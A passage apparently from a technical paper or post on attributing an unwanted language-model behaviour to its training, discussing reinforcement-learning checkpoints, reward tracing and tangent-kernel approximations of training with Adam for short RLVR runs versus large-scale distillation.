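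If the unwanted behaviour doesn't appear in any earlier version of the model, the checkpoints from reinforcement learning become more important. They may show that a harmless habit grew first and the unwanted behaviour developed from it. In that case, the developer would look for the rewards that favoured the intermediate steps, as well as those that favoured the final result.

Laziness could make this search easier. When a stage of training stays close to linear, the change in the model's output on any prompt is approximately a sum of contributions from the training examples, and the tangent kernel determines the size of each contribution. Malladi and colleagues derived a version of the kernel for the early part of training with Adam, which replaces some tangent features with their signs. A developer could use such a kernel to look for the examples that contributed most to a behaviour. This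 seems feasible for short RLVR runs like those that Nguyen and colleagues studied. It would be much less reliable for large-scale distillation, where the tangent features themselves change during training.
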